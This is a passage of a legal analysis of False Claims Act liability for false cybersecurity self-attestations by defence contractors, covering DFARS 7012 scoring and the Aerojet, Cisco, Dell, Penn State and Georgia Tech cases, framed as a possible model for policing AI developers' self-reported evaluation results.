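# False Claims Act liability for contractors' cybersecurity self-attestations, and whether it could police AI developers' evaluation results

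## What contractors attest to, and how the False Claims Act punishes a false claim

The False Claims Act (FCA) is the United States government's main civil statute against fraud on public money. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal funds, or causes someone else to submit one, owes the government three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. Congress passed the law in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army, and government lawyers have since used it against hospitals, drug companies, banks and universities. Since 2021, the Justice Department has also specifically targeted contractors that misstate how well they protect the government's information.

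Contractors have had plenty of room to misstate their cybersecurity, because the Defense Department buys from far more companies than it could inspect and has mostly let them vouch for themselves. An assurance that the buyer accepts without any outside check is called a self-attestation. Self-attestations cost the government almost nothing to collect. The prospect of a later FCA suit, often started by an employee, is supposed to keep contractors honest.

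AI developers similarly test their own models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, then report the results. Everyone else has to decide how much to trust those reports. The Justice Department's five years of cybersecurity cases make it easier to judge whether fraud liability could keep developers honest about their evaluations.

### The clause and the score

The contractor's duty comes from a contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). Practitioners call it DFARS 7012, after the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Pentagon's additions to federal procurement rules. Contracting officers put it in every defence contract except those purely for off-the-shelf goods. The clause protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified but sensitive material such as engineering drawings, specifications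 or source code with a military or space use. A contractor must provide "adequate security" for every system of its own that holds or carries this information. At a minimum, that means meeting NIST SP 800-171, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement those controls.

The clause also requires a contractor to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it, and to keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case investigators want them. The contractor must include the same clause in any subcontract under which the subcontractor will handle the protected information. A contractor that thinks a control does not apply to it, or that has an equally good substitute, can ask the department's chief information officer in writing for a ruling. This gives contractors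 an honest way to leave out a control, and a company that skips one without asking has no ruling to support its decision.

The catalogue has 110 requirements in fourteen families, including access control, staff training and physical protection. A Pentagon order, published by the industry group ND-ISAC as *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, holds contractors to Revision 2 even as new revisions appear. One of the 110 requires the contractor to write a system security plan that describes the system's boundaries, what it connects to, and how the contractor meets each of the other requirements. For any requirement it has not yet met, the contractor must also write a plan of action explaining how and when it will do so.

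The assessment score reduces all this to one number. The Pentagon published the scoring method in 2020, and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces it for applicants. A contractor starts at 110 and loses points for every requirement it has not met: 5 for a gap that could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of protected data, 3 for a gap with a specific and confined effect, and 1 for a gap with a limited or indirect effect. Partial work earns no credit, except on multi-factor login and encryption, where a contractor loses 3 points instead of 5 if the control is partly implemented.

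A hypothetical machine shop makes parts from Navy drawings. It has written its security plan and met most of the requirements in the catalogue, but it has four gaps.

| Gap | Points lost | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls which USB sticks staff plug into company machines | 5 | 105 |
| Multi-factor login covers remote and privileged users only | 3 | 102 |
| Mobile devices hold drawings without encryption | 3 | 99 |
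| Departed employees' usernames go straight to new staff | 1 | 98 |

If the shop has no plan of action for these gaps, it fails one more requirement, worth 3 points, and its score falls to 95. Having a plan does not restore the points lost for the gaps themselves. In the methodology's own example, a login rollout that is three-quarters finished, with a plan of action for the rest, still scores as not implemented.

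The weights total 313, far more than 110, so a contractor's score can fall well below zero. Forty-four requirements carry up to 5 points, fourteen carry 3 and fifty-one carry 1. A company that had written its security plan and done nothing else would score -203. The plan is the only requirement without a weight, because assessors work from it. Under the Pentagon's rules, an assessment cannot be completed or scored without a plan, so a company that lacks one has no valid score to file.

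The scoring leaves some room for judgement. A control with a "temporary deficiency", such as a software patch that invalidates an encryption module's certification, counts as implemented as long as the contractor is properly working on a fix, and the methodology sets no fixed time limit. A control that a laboratory instrument cannot run can also count as implemented if the security plan describes the exception. Two honest people could score the same network a few points apart, but a 200-point gap would be hard to explain by differences in judgement.

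The Pentagon's methodology assigns a self-computed score a confidence level of "Low". For "Medium" confidence, trained department staff read the security plan. For "High" confidence, they also examine evidence such as scan results, system inventories and a demonstration of the login system, usually on site. The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), the department's team of assessors, does most of this work.

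From late 2020, *Subpart 204.73* of the supplement required a contracting officer to confirm, before awarding or extending a contract, that the contractor had posted a self-computed score no more than three years old in a department database. The contractor posted the summary score without the security plan or the evidence. The contract clause in Defense Acquisition Regulations System (2021) also required the date by which the contractor expected to reach 110. The rule set no minimum score, so on its face a company could report an honest 60 with a date and still win the contract, which makes an inflated score rather harder to excuse.

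This separate filing duty ended on February 1, 2026, according to *Why the RFO Ended DFARS 7019 and 7020*, an article by the compliance vendor Summit 7. CMMC, the department's newer certification scheme, still includes self-assessment, and eCFR's *§ 170.24 CMMC Scoring Methodology* uses the same weights of 5, 3 and 1. DFARS 7012 remains in force, and the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) confirmed in July that contractors must still meet Revision 2.

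### What a plaintiff has to prove

Poor security alone is a breach of contract, for which the government has ordinary contract remedies. To win under the FCA, the government or a private plaintiff must show that, more likely than not, the contractor knowingly made a false claim and the falsehood was material.

A claim is a request for federal money, typically an invoice, and it need not go directly to the government. A subcontractor's bill to a larger contractor counts if federal money will pay it, and so does a university's draw on a research grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* lists seven kinds of forbidden conduct, including conspiracy and the "reverse" false claim, in which someone avoids paying a debt to the government. Cybersecurity plaintiffs mostly rely on two, presenting a false claim and making a false statement that is material to one. All seven involve federal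 money or property, so a company that misleads the public about its security but never bills the government or owes it anything has not violated the FCA.

Courts have spent more time on falsity, because contractors don't describe their cybersecurity on an invoice for machined parts. The easy case is express falsity, where a company states something untrue, such as a score of 110 or a signed certificate that it meets every control, and then asks for payment.

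Under the theory of implied falsity, a bill can be false because of what it omits. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenage patient at a Massachusetts mental health clinic died after a reaction to medication that clinic staff had prescribed. Her parents later learned that most of the people treating her lacked the licences or supervision that state rules required. The clinic had billed the state's Medicaid programme using codes for specific kinds of counselling and identification numbers for particular job titles, without disclosing that staff lacked the required licences. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a bill can be false when it makes specific representations about what was provided but omits the biller's breach of a material requirement, making those representations misleading half-truths. The justices declined to decide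 whether every request for payment implies that the biller has complied with its contract. That question matters for cybersecurity because an invoice for parts is much less specific than a billing code for counselling by a qualified therapist.

Plaintiffs can also base a case on lies the contractor told to win the contract. Under this theory, called fraud in the inducement, every later invoice is a false claim, even if the invoice itself is accurate. The Supreme Court accepted the idea as early as 1943, in *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess*, a case about electrical contractors who had rigged their bids for public works. The theory fits a false posted score well, because the officer could not award the contract without a score on file.

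The materiality requirement keeps the statute from treating every breach of a rule as fraud. The U.S. Code (2010) defines a material falsehood as one with "a natural tendency to influence, or be capable of influencing" payment. In *Escobar* the Court called this standard demanding. Labelling a requirement a condition of payment counts in the plaintiff's favour but does not prove materiality, and neither does the government's option to refuse payment. Proof that the government consistently refuses to pay when it finds this sort of breach is stronger evidence for the plaintiff. The Court considered it very strong evidence against materiality if officials knew about the breach and paid in full anyway. As an example of an absurd result, the Court described a health contract that required providers to buy American-made staplers, under which a provider that owned foreign ones would commit fraud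 by billing for treatment.

If the machine shop with a true score of 98 had posted 110, a jury might well think that no contracting officer would have cared. The shop's lawyers would add that the award rule set no minimum score. But the contract required the controls regardless of how the score was used in the award, and this counterargument gets stronger as the true score gets lower.

A contractor is liable for a false claim only if it acted "knowingly," so an error alone is not enough. The Act's definition, published on govinfo, covers anyone who has actual knowledge that the information is false, or who acts in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. A plaintiff does not have to prove specific intent to defraud.

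For years, defendants had a good defense when the underlying rule was unclear. They offered a reading of the rule that allowed their conduct, and argued that nobody can knowingly break a rule that reasonable people read differently. *Reasonable, but Wrong*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, warned that a defendant who intended to cheat could escape liability by finding an ambiguity afterward. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Two pharmacy chains had sold many prescriptions at discount prices while reporting higher figures to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" prices. A lower court had ruled for them because the phrase was open to interpretation. The justices unanimously held that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it actually believed when it submitted the claim, not on a reading its lawyers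 came up with later. A defendant that was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claims were false, and submitted them anyway, has acted recklessly.

For a contractor with a posted score, this makes the internal record the main evidence. An IT manager who misread the encryption rules and arrived at 98 instead of 95 has made an honest mistake. But if a consultant tells the same company that its true score is below zero, and managers leave 98 in the database and keep sending invoices, they will find it hard to claim an honest disagreement about the scoring. A company that posts 110 without assessing anything has the same problem, because failing to check is not a defence.

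### What a false claim costs

A defendant that loses pays three times the damages, plus a civil penalty for each violation. The statute set the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, and inflation adjustments have raised it to between $14,308 and $28,619, according to eCFR's *§ 85.5 Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015*. The White House budget office (OMB) canceled the usual 2026 increase in a memo, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026), because a lapse in government funding meant there was no consumer price figure for October 2025.

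Suppose the same machine shop behaves worse. Its managers know its true score is -40, but they post 110 to win a two-year Navy contract worth $6 million. The shop delivers good parts and sends 24 monthly invoices. If the court decides that $400,000 of the price was for security the shop never installed, and treats that amount as the government's loss, tripling it gives $1.2 million in damages. Penalties on the 24 invoices add between $343,392 and $686,856, for a total judgment of between $1.54 million and $1.89 million.

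That sum depends almost entirely on the $400,000, which is open to dispute. The shop would argue that the Navy got every part it paid for and lost nothing. Treble damages would then be zero, though the penalties would remain. The government would argue that it would never have hired the shop had it known the truth, so its loss is the whole $6 million, which triples to $18 million. A court can price a replacement for a product that doesn't work, but it has no obvious market price to use when drawings sat on a poorly defended network and perhaps were never stolen. Both sides therefore have good reason to settle.

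The court may reduce damages to double the loss if the violator hands over what it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation and cooperates fully, provided that no case has begun and that it did not yet know of an investigation. Settlements tend to come to about double the loss anyway. *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*, an analysis by the legal technology company HaystackID, describes that as the standard multiplier. The Justice Department has also long refrained from asking for penalties when it settles, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), though it did ask for them in April 2026 in a case about corporate diversity programmes. At double the loss and with no penalties, the machine shop would settle for about $800,000.

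A plaintiff must sue within six years of the violation or within three years of when the responsible officials learned or should have learned the facts, whichever is later, but no more than ten years after the violation. A contractor can therefore be sued over a score posted in 2021 until 2027, and in some circumstances until 2031.

### How a whistleblower's suit runs

The government can start an FCA case itself, but more often a private person does, in a *qui tam* suit. The name comes from a Latin phrase for someone who sues on the king's behalf as well as their own. The plaintiff, called the relator, is usually a current or former employee. Congress made these suits much more attractive in 1986. The Senate committee behind that reform concluded that the government could not cope without help from citizens, citing 2,311 fraud investigations at the Defense Department in 1984, up 30 percent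 in two years (Senate, 1986).

Suppose the machine shop's IT manager hires a lawyer and files a complaint. Under the procedure on govinfo, she must also give the government a written account of substantially all the material evidence she has. The judge receives the complaint in private, and it stays under seal for at least 60 days. While it is sealed, her employer does not receive a copy and she can tell almost nobody about it, though she may well still work there.

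The Justice Department then investigates. It can demand documents and sworn testimony, and it can bring in the agency's own specialists, who in a cybersecurity case may be able to assess the network themselves. Sixty days is rarely enough, so prosecutors ask the judge for more time. Judges tend to grant it, and a case can stay sealed for years. In May 2026 the department told its lawyers to finish their first review of suits about state-run benefit programmes within 60 days where practicable, and within 120 at most. Gibson Dunn doubted that these deadlines were realistic, since complaints often reach the responsible office late. It also raised the possibility that other investigations, which include those into cybersecurity, would slow down to make room.

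The department then decides whether to intervene, decline, or ask the court to dismiss the suit. If it intervenes, it takes over the main responsibility for the case, and the relator remains a party. If it declines, she may continue alone in the government's name, largely at her own lawyers' expense. Many cases settle before they are litigated in public, because the judge lifts the seal just enough for the government to show the defendant the allegations and negotiate. The public then first learns of the case when the settlement is announced.

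A relator gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government intervenes, and 25 to 30 percent if it declines and she wins or settles on her own. The IT manager would get between $120,000 and $200,000 from an $800,000 settlement after intervention. If she had gone on alone and won the lower of the two judgments above, she would get roughly $386,000 to $463,000, but she would have taken much more risk. A successful relator can also recover legal fees from the defendant. A court may reduce the share of a relator who planned and started the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for her part in it gets nothing.

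The FCA also provides a remedy for retaliation. An employee, contractor or agent who is punished for taking lawful steps toward an FCA suit, or for other efforts to stop a violation, can sue for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The person need not have filed a *qui tam* suit, so an engineer who lost her job for objecting internally may have a case. She has three years to bring it. These remedies offer little protection against other employers, who may quietly choose not to hire her.

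Relators filed about 980 suits in fiscal 2024 and 1,297 in fiscal 2025, a record at the time, and Gibson Dunn counts more than 780 in the first half of fiscal 2026. Much of the growth came from data miners rather than insiders. Data miners are people and firms who search public spending records for signs of fraud, and they filed more than 45 percent of the suits since fiscal 2024. They are unlikely to help much with cybersecurity, because only Defense Department personnel can see the score database, apart from each contractor's access to its own entries. An outsider therefore cannot check a company's posted score against its network. Apart from government assessors, the people who could notice a false score are those who work on the system or advise the company about it.

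### The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative

Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021. She was telling contractors and their employees that the Justice Department would use the existing False Claims Act against companies that put government information or systems at risk. The initiative created no new offence or penalty.

The announcement named three kinds of conduct: knowingly providing deficient cybersecurity products or services, knowingly misrepresenting cybersecurity practices or protocols, and knowingly violating duties to monitor and report incidents and breaches. A false assessment score is a misrepresentation of practices. A contractor that knowingly fails to report a break-in within the 72-hour deadline in DFARS 7012 has violated a reporting duty. The first category covers vendors who knowingly sell the government insecure products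 or services, even if their own networks are secure.

The initiative began under President Biden, and the second Trump administration has kept the cases going. In the year to September 2025 the department reached nine cybersecurity settlements worth $52 million. That was less than one percent of the year's $6.8 billion in FCA recoveries, though the law blog Data Protection Report calls it a prominent share. In the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* (June 2026), Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate promised further investigations of contractors' cybersecurity. The administration set up a National Fraud Enforcement Division in April 2026, and at the end of July lawyers on both sides were still waiting to hear whether it would take over FCA work from the Civil Division.

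Brenna Jenny, the deputy assistant attorney general who oversees FCA enforcement, said at a conference in January 2026 that cyber-fraud cases are "not about data breaches" but are "premised on misrepresentations", according to HaystackID. This follows from the statute, none of whose elements requires a breach. It also fits the Pentagon's *Subpart 204.73*, which bars officials from treating a reported incident as proof, by itself, that the contractor's security was inadequate. The distinction is a little less clean than Jenny made it sound, since one of the three kinds of conduct in the 2021 announcement does involve breaches, although the offence is failing to report them. A contractor with weak defences that posts its real score and reports incidents on time may lose business or face a claim for breach of contract, but the Justice Department would have little basis for a fraud case.

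## Aerojet Rocketdyne: whether cybersecurity promises are material to payment

*United States ex rel. Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne* was a whistleblower suit that reached a jury trial in 2022. Aerojet makes propulsion systems for missiles, satellites and launch vehicles, and its main customers were the Defense Department and NASA. Brian Markus, who had run its cybersecurity compliance, alleged that it won contracts from both by misstating how well it protected their technical data. The main dispute was whether the agencies cared about the security of Aerojet's network. A court may struggle to tell when a contractor neglects its network but delivers a working product and the agency keeps paying.

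### What Aerojet told its customers

Markus joined the company in June 2014, nine months after an outside firm reported on a series of breaches. The firm described four incidents in which "huge quantities of data" left the network of Rocketdyne, which merged with Aerojet and whose systems Aerojet later combined with its own. Markus said the company promised him a budget of $10 million to $15 million, five to ten employees and up to 25 contractors. According to The Record's *Rocket maker agrees to pay $9 million to settle allegations*, he alleged in his complaint that he got $3.8 million, two employees and seven contractors. He also alleged that Aerojet claimed credit for security equipment still in its box.

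Defence contracts at the time included the first version of DFARS 7012, from November 2013. It required about sixty controls the Pentagon had picked from NIST SP 800-53, a longer catalogue than the later SP 800-171. A contractor could explain to officials why a control did not apply or what it was using instead, though NASA's own clause had no provision for substitutes. The Pentagon did not yet have a method for scoring compliance. Aerojet described its compliance in letters, emails and meetings, and nobody kept a record of what people said in the meetings.

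In 2014 Aerojet hired Emagined Security to audit its compliance, and the auditors found that it fully met 5 of the Pentagon's 59 controls. That September Aerojet sent the Army a table showing 10 controls "in place and compliant", and it sent the same table to several other agencies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Memorandum and Order Re* (2022), Aerojet did not explain the difference, although staff preparing the table had acknowledged the lower figure in internal emails. One auditing firm got into the network within four hours and recommended immediate action.

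Ten out of 59 is a low number, and an officer willing to accept it might have accepted five. A letter to the Air Force the same year was harder to defend. In it, Aerojet wrote that it complied with "the majority of the clause's requirements" and indicated that it at least partly met all of them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Statement of Interest in Connection with Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion* (2021) compared the letter with the audit, in which Emagined had found 35 controls partly in place and 19 not in place at all. Aerojet could perhaps have reached a "majority" by counting the partial ones, but the other 19 would still have contradicted its indication that it at least partly met every requirement.

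In July 2015 Markus refused to sign documents stating that the company now complied. He called its ethics hotline and filed an internal report. Aerojet fired him on September 14, and he filed his *qui tam* suit about six weeks later. In June 2018 the government declined to take over the case. Markus pursued the fraud claims himself, while his claims over the firing went to private arbitration under an agreement he had signed with the company.

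### The defence that the government knew and kept paying

Aerojet asked Judge William Shubb to dismiss the fraud claims, arguing that any misstatements were immaterial. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they plausibly amount to a violation. Shubb let the claims proceed in May 2019 after considering four arguments that other contractors could easily reuse (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Memorandum & Order Re*, 2019).

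Aerojet's best argument was that it had told its customers it did not comply. Under *Escobar*, if officials pay in full despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violated requirement was not material. Shubb answered that a partial disclosure does not relieve a contractor of liability. Markus alleged that Aerojet had left some required controls out of its report, overstated its progress on others and chosen the data it wanted officials to see. Under *Escobar*, such a half-truth can itself be a false statement.

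Some of the documents Aerojet submitted to the court helped Markus. They concerned an urgent contract for which the Pentagon had told the contracting officer that it could not waive the security rules. The officer could still award the contract, but Aerojet could not handle controlled technical information until it fully complied. Based on Aerojet's disclosure letter, a Pentagon representative thought that compliance would "be a relatively simple matter". If the letter was misleading, it misled an official on a point directly relevant to the award.

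Aerojet also pointed out that both agencies kept signing contracts with it after the government investigated Markus's allegations. Shubb replied that the misstatements had to be material when the government entered into and paid on the earlier contracts, and that the later contracts might involve different facts. He also drew no conclusion from the government's decision not to take over the suit. The government had not taken over *Escobar* either, and it may decline a good case because it has too few lawyers or trusts the relator's lawyers to handle it.

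Aerojet argued that cybersecurity was not central to the bargain because the contracts were for missile defence and rocket engines. But Markus alleged that the contracts incorporated the security rules, and a company that failed those rules could not handle certain technical data. Shubb reasoned that a false statement about compliance could therefore have affected how much of the engine work Aerojet could do.

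Aerojet also argued that the whole defence industry fell short of the rules. The Pentagon kept amending them and issuing guidance to ease the burden, which Aerojet took to mean that nobody expected full compliance. Shubb thought that even if that was true, the size of a company's shortfall could still matter to the government's decision to hire it. Aerojet had no evidence that the government had knowingly paid a company as far out of compliance as Aerojet was.

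Shubb distinguished an earlier suit against Raytheon, which failed because the relator had alleged only general violations of contract terms that the government labelled mandatory. Markus, by contrast, could identify particular statements made to particular officials. He lost a conspiracy claim because a company cannot conspire with its own subsidiary or officers.

### The Justice Department's brief

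On October 20, 2021, two weeks after announcing the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief in which it advises a court on the law without joining the case. The government still had a stake in the outcome because it would receive most of any recovery, and a bad ruling could have made its future cases harder.

The U.S. Department of Justice argued that a relator's complaint contains only unproven allegations. Relators accuse hundreds of contractors every year, and agencies cannot refuse to deal with all of them. The government's knowledge would count against materiality only if officials knew about the particular failings, including how serious they were and how long they had lasted. General awareness that the industry was struggling would not be enough.

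The department added that even fully informed officials may keep paying because they cannot do without the goods. It cited a ruling about supplies for American troops in a war zone. That reasoning applies fairly well to missile engines. Taken too far, though, it would prevent contractors from using the government's response after it learns of a violation, which is the best evidence of what the government cares about.

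Appeals courts have disagreed about how much weight that behaviour deserves. The First Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over a medical device partly because the Food and Drug Administration had not withdrawn its approval after hearing the relator's allegations. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions Shubb had to follow, rejected that reasoning in a case about a drug.

The department also disputed Aerojet's claim that a Pentagon employee, Gary Guissanie, had said contractors could not possibly implement the 2013 clause. According to the department, Guissanie had said they could not implement all 263 controls in the larger catalogue, and gave that as the reason for choosing only 61.

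### Why materiality went to a jury

Both sides asked Shubb for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute. On February 1, 2022, he denied both requests as to the claim of fraud in the inducement.

Shubb did narrow the case. Markus had listed 18 contracts, and Shubb excluded six that agencies awarded after the suit began. Of the other twelve, six contained a security clause and a seventh incorporated one through an attached form. Markus argued that the last five incorporated the clauses through other documents, but he produced no evidence, so Shubb excluded them too.

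On the seven remaining contracts, the evidence of materiality was mixed. Aerojet had repeatedly admitted that it did not comply, and some officials understood this and were working with it on a waiver. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found no evidence that the agencies had seen the audit findings or heard about the 2013 data losses. Aerojet said those losses happened on Rocketdyne's network before the merger, when Aerojet did not control the critical systems. The court left the jury to decide whether the weaknesses had persisted after the merger.

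Materiality depended on the same uncertain facts. The contracts expressly required compliance, and a jury could infer that compliance mattered to the government, which cannot protect its information without knowing how well its contractors protect it. Aerojet named other non-compliant contractors that the government had hired, but Shubb had no evidence about the circumstances of those contracts and would not guess whether they were comparable. He also could not conclude that the government had actual knowledge of Aerojet's violations when it paid, because the two sides disputed how much Aerojet had disclosed. Shubb held in 2019 that Markus had plausibly alleged materiality, and in 2022 that a jury could reasonably find it. He did not rule in either opinion that the non-compliance was material, although National Law Review's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Trial and Settlement* describes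 the 2019 decision that way.

Markus lost his other theory, false certification, because his only example was an invoice under a contract that NASA awarded in April 2016, after he had sued. The case therefore did not settle whether an ordinary invoice for rocket engines implies anything about the state of the contractor's network.

### Damages when the engines worked

Markus asked Shubb to fix the damages at $19.04 billion, triple the roughly $6.35 billion the government had paid on all invoices under the contracts that Markus said Aerojet won by fraud. Aerojet asked for a ruling that the government had suffered no actual loss. Shubb rejected both figures because the evidence did not establish that everything Aerojet delivered was worthless, as Markus assumed, or that the government got full value, as Aerojet assumed. He left the amount to the jury.

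The Justice Department had suggested a position in between. It argued that the government had paid for both rocket engines and secure storage of its technical data, so if Aerojet failed to provide the secure storage, the government got less than it paid for, even if nobody stole any data. One case it cited involved a supplier that sold the Army brake shoes without running the tests its contract required. An appeals court upheld damages because the shoes came without the assurance that regular testing provides. Under this approach, the loss is at least the difference in value between what the government bargained for and what it received. The department did not explain how to calculate that difference when a contract sets no separate price for security.

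The trial opened on April 26, 2022, and the parties settled the next day. Markus had sought at least $2.6 billion before trebling. The court approved the settlement on July 5, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which notes that Aerojet denied any violation. The company paid $9 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*, and Markus received $2.61 million of it. Bloomberg Law's *Aerojet Rocketdyne, Whistleblower Settle Cybersecurity Suit* (2022) reports that Aerojet also paid confidential sums for legal fees and for its separate dispute with Markus.

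Markus waited nearly seven years for his share of the settlement. It was 29 percent, close to the top of the 25 to 30 percent range for a relator whose suit the government has declined. If the government had taken over the case, he could have received at most 25 percent of the same settlement, or $2.25 million.

The settlement was about a third of one percent of the damages Markus sought before trebling. If the parties settled for the usual double damages, they valued the government's loss at about $4.5 million. That is less than the gap between the security budget Markus said the company had promised him and the one he got.

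Morrison Foerster's *Aerojet Settles False Claims Act Case* (2022) observed that the settlement left lawyers without a fully litigated test case. The jurors never decided whether contracting officers would have acted differently if they had read the audit, or what the missing security was worth. No appeals court reviewed Shubb's reasoning, and a trial judge's rulings do not bind other judges. Contractors elsewhere can still argue that security failures were not material to an agency that heard the allegations and kept buying, and that argument should have a better chance in the First Circuit than it had in California.

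### Flaws in a product: Cisco and Dell

Relators have also sued over the security of products the government bought, rather than the seller's own network. The first such suit to produce a payout was against Cisco, and it began a decade before the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. James Glenn worked in Denmark for NetDesign, a Cisco partner. In 2008 he warned Cisco that a hacker who got into one camera in its video surveillance system could take control of the whole network. The system's customers included Los Angeles International Airport and all four main branches of the armed forces, according to BusinessWorld's *Cisco whistleblower gets first False Claims payout over cybersecurity*. When Cisco failed to act, Glenn spoke to an airport police detective who served on an FBI terrorism task force.

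He sued in May 2011. The state buyers contended that Cisco had known of the flaws since May 2008 and that, until it published a security advisory in July 2013, they had paid for the software on the basis of false claims. Cisco replied that a guide it released in February 2009 had dealt with the problem, according to NAAG's *Settlement Agreement* (2019). The suit stayed sealed for eight years, until the company settled for $8.6 million. Of that, $2.6 million went to the federal government and up to $6 million to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cisco to Pay $8.6M to End Cybersecurity False Claims Case* (2019).

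Cisco put Glenn's share at about $1.6 million and called the payment in effect a partial refund. It said there was no evidence of any breach and that standards had changed since it sold the software. The change in standards is a weaker explanation because the company had been told about the flaw in 2008. Cisco neither admitted nor denied liability to the states, and the settlement did not resolve whether the flaw was material to the buyers.

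A judge did decide that issue in *United States ex rel. Adams v. Dell*, and the relator lost. Phillip Adams was a computer hardware expert who had investigated Dell's machines from outside the company. He alleged that chips in computers sold to the government contained leftover functions, such as a controller for floppy disk drives the machines no longer had, and that an attacker could use these functions to disable a machine. He called this a "Hardware Trojan". Adams sued in April 2015, and the government declined to join five months later.

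In *Adams v. Dell Computer Corporation* (2020), Thomas Hogan, a federal judge in Washington, accepted at this early stage that a security flaw could make Dell's warranty of defect-free computers false. He still dismissed the suit, partly because Adams had not shown why the flaw would be material. Adams relied on policies that told agencies to limit vulnerabilities in their systems and fix those they found, so a single flaw would not necessarily have stopped a purchase. He also did not allege that the contracts required Dell to follow those policies. Markus could argue materiality more easily because Aerojet's contracts contained the security clause and officials had discussed the company's compliance before buying.

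Hogan also gave slightly more weight than Shubb to the government's continued purchases. Agencies kept buying Dell computers after Adams told Justice Department staff about the flaw. Hogan would not assume that every agency knew what those staff knew, but he counted the purchases as some evidence that the flaw was immaterial.

Adams also had trouble showing that Dell knew about the flaw, because he said he had found it "against all odds", using methods he had invented. He accused Dell of separating its engineers from its sales staff to keep the salespeople ignorant, and Hogan answered that companies commonly organise themselves that way. In March 2022, four weeks before the Aerojet trial, Hogan refused to let Adams amend his complaint, according to Skadden's *Dell Secures Dismissal of Qui Tam Action* (2022). Markus did not have to explain how Aerojet could have known about its failings, because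 the company had commissioned the audit itself and its staff had discussed the result by email.

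## Penn State and Georgia Tech: suits against universities

Aerojet described its compliance in letters and meetings, and the parties later disputed what it had told officials. From late 2020, contractors instead posted an assessment score in a Pentagon database, with a target date for closing any gaps. Two research universities have since paid to settle suits over what they posted. The Justice Department challenged Penn State's target dates and alleged that Georgia Tech's score did not describe a real system.

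The way universities divide responsibility for security makes such errors likely. A professor wins the contract and runs the laboratory, which often has its own computers and IT staff, while a central office deals with the government. Julie Bracker, the lawyer who brought both suits, said they concerned institutions that had failed to make sure their lead researchers protected the government's information.

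### Penn State's repair dates

Penn State agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.25 million in a case covering 15 contracts and subcontracts that involved the Defense Department or NASA. According to the Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*, the university failed between 2018 and 2023 to implement security controls that the contracts required, and for some of the work it used an outside cloud service that did not meet the Pentagon's requirements for protected information. The announcement did not identify the missing controls.

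Penn State's scores showed that some controls were missing. The department alleged that the university misrepresented when it would implement those controls and did not pursue its plans for doing so.

A target date is a forecast, so a contractor that misses one has not necessarily lied. The date is false if the people who posted it knew that nobody was working toward it, or did not care whether anybody was. The date can matter a good deal to the buyer, because an officer might accept a low score from a contractor that expects to close its gaps within six months. An assessor can catch an inflated score on the day a contractor posts it, but a false date is hard to detect before it passes unless somebody asks for evidence of progress.

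Matthew Decker could see whether there was any progress because he was chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory from November 2015 to March 2023. He sued in October 2022, while he still worked there. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, he said that he had taken the problems to university leaders and that his concerns were suppressed. *DOJ Continues Crackdown on Cybersecurity Compliance with $1.25M FCA Settlement* (2024) recounts that the parties obtained a long pause in the case so that the government could finish investigating. DIBCAC, the Pentagon's assessment team, was among the agencies that assisted in the investigation.

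The judge unsealed the suit before the Justice Department had intervened, and the department then intervened through the settlement, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025). Decker received $250,000, a fifth of the payment, and Penn State paid his lawyers another $150,000. The university did not admit liability. Unlike nearly every earlier cybersecurity settlement, this one did not state how much of the money was restitution. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) suggested that without a breach the government may have struggled to prove a loss.

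### A laboratory without antivirus software

Georgia Tech's case produced a much fuller public record. Christopher Craig, who managed the university's cybersecurity staff, and Kyle Koza, who was its principal security engineer, sued in July 2022. The government joined the suit in February 2024, and that August the Department of Justice filed its own 99-page complaint, *United States’ Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024). Georgia Tech denied the allegations and no court decided whether they were true, but many rest on sworn testimony from its current and former employees.

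The complaint centred on the Astrolavos Lab, whose researchers study how to identify the people behind cyberattacks. The lab worked on two Pentagon contracts. Georgia Tech billed $21.9 million for the first, a joint project of the Air Force and DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) that ran from late 2016 to the end of 2021. DARPA awarded the second, known as Smoke, in October 2022 and had paid $9.3 million on it by the time of the complaint.

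The lab had no system security plan until February 2020, more than three years into the first contract and two years after the Pentagon's deadline. The plan covered the lab's servers and its director's laptop but left out most of the other desktops and laptops, which researchers used to log in to the servers. The lab's head of IT later testified that leaving them out "wasn't correct".

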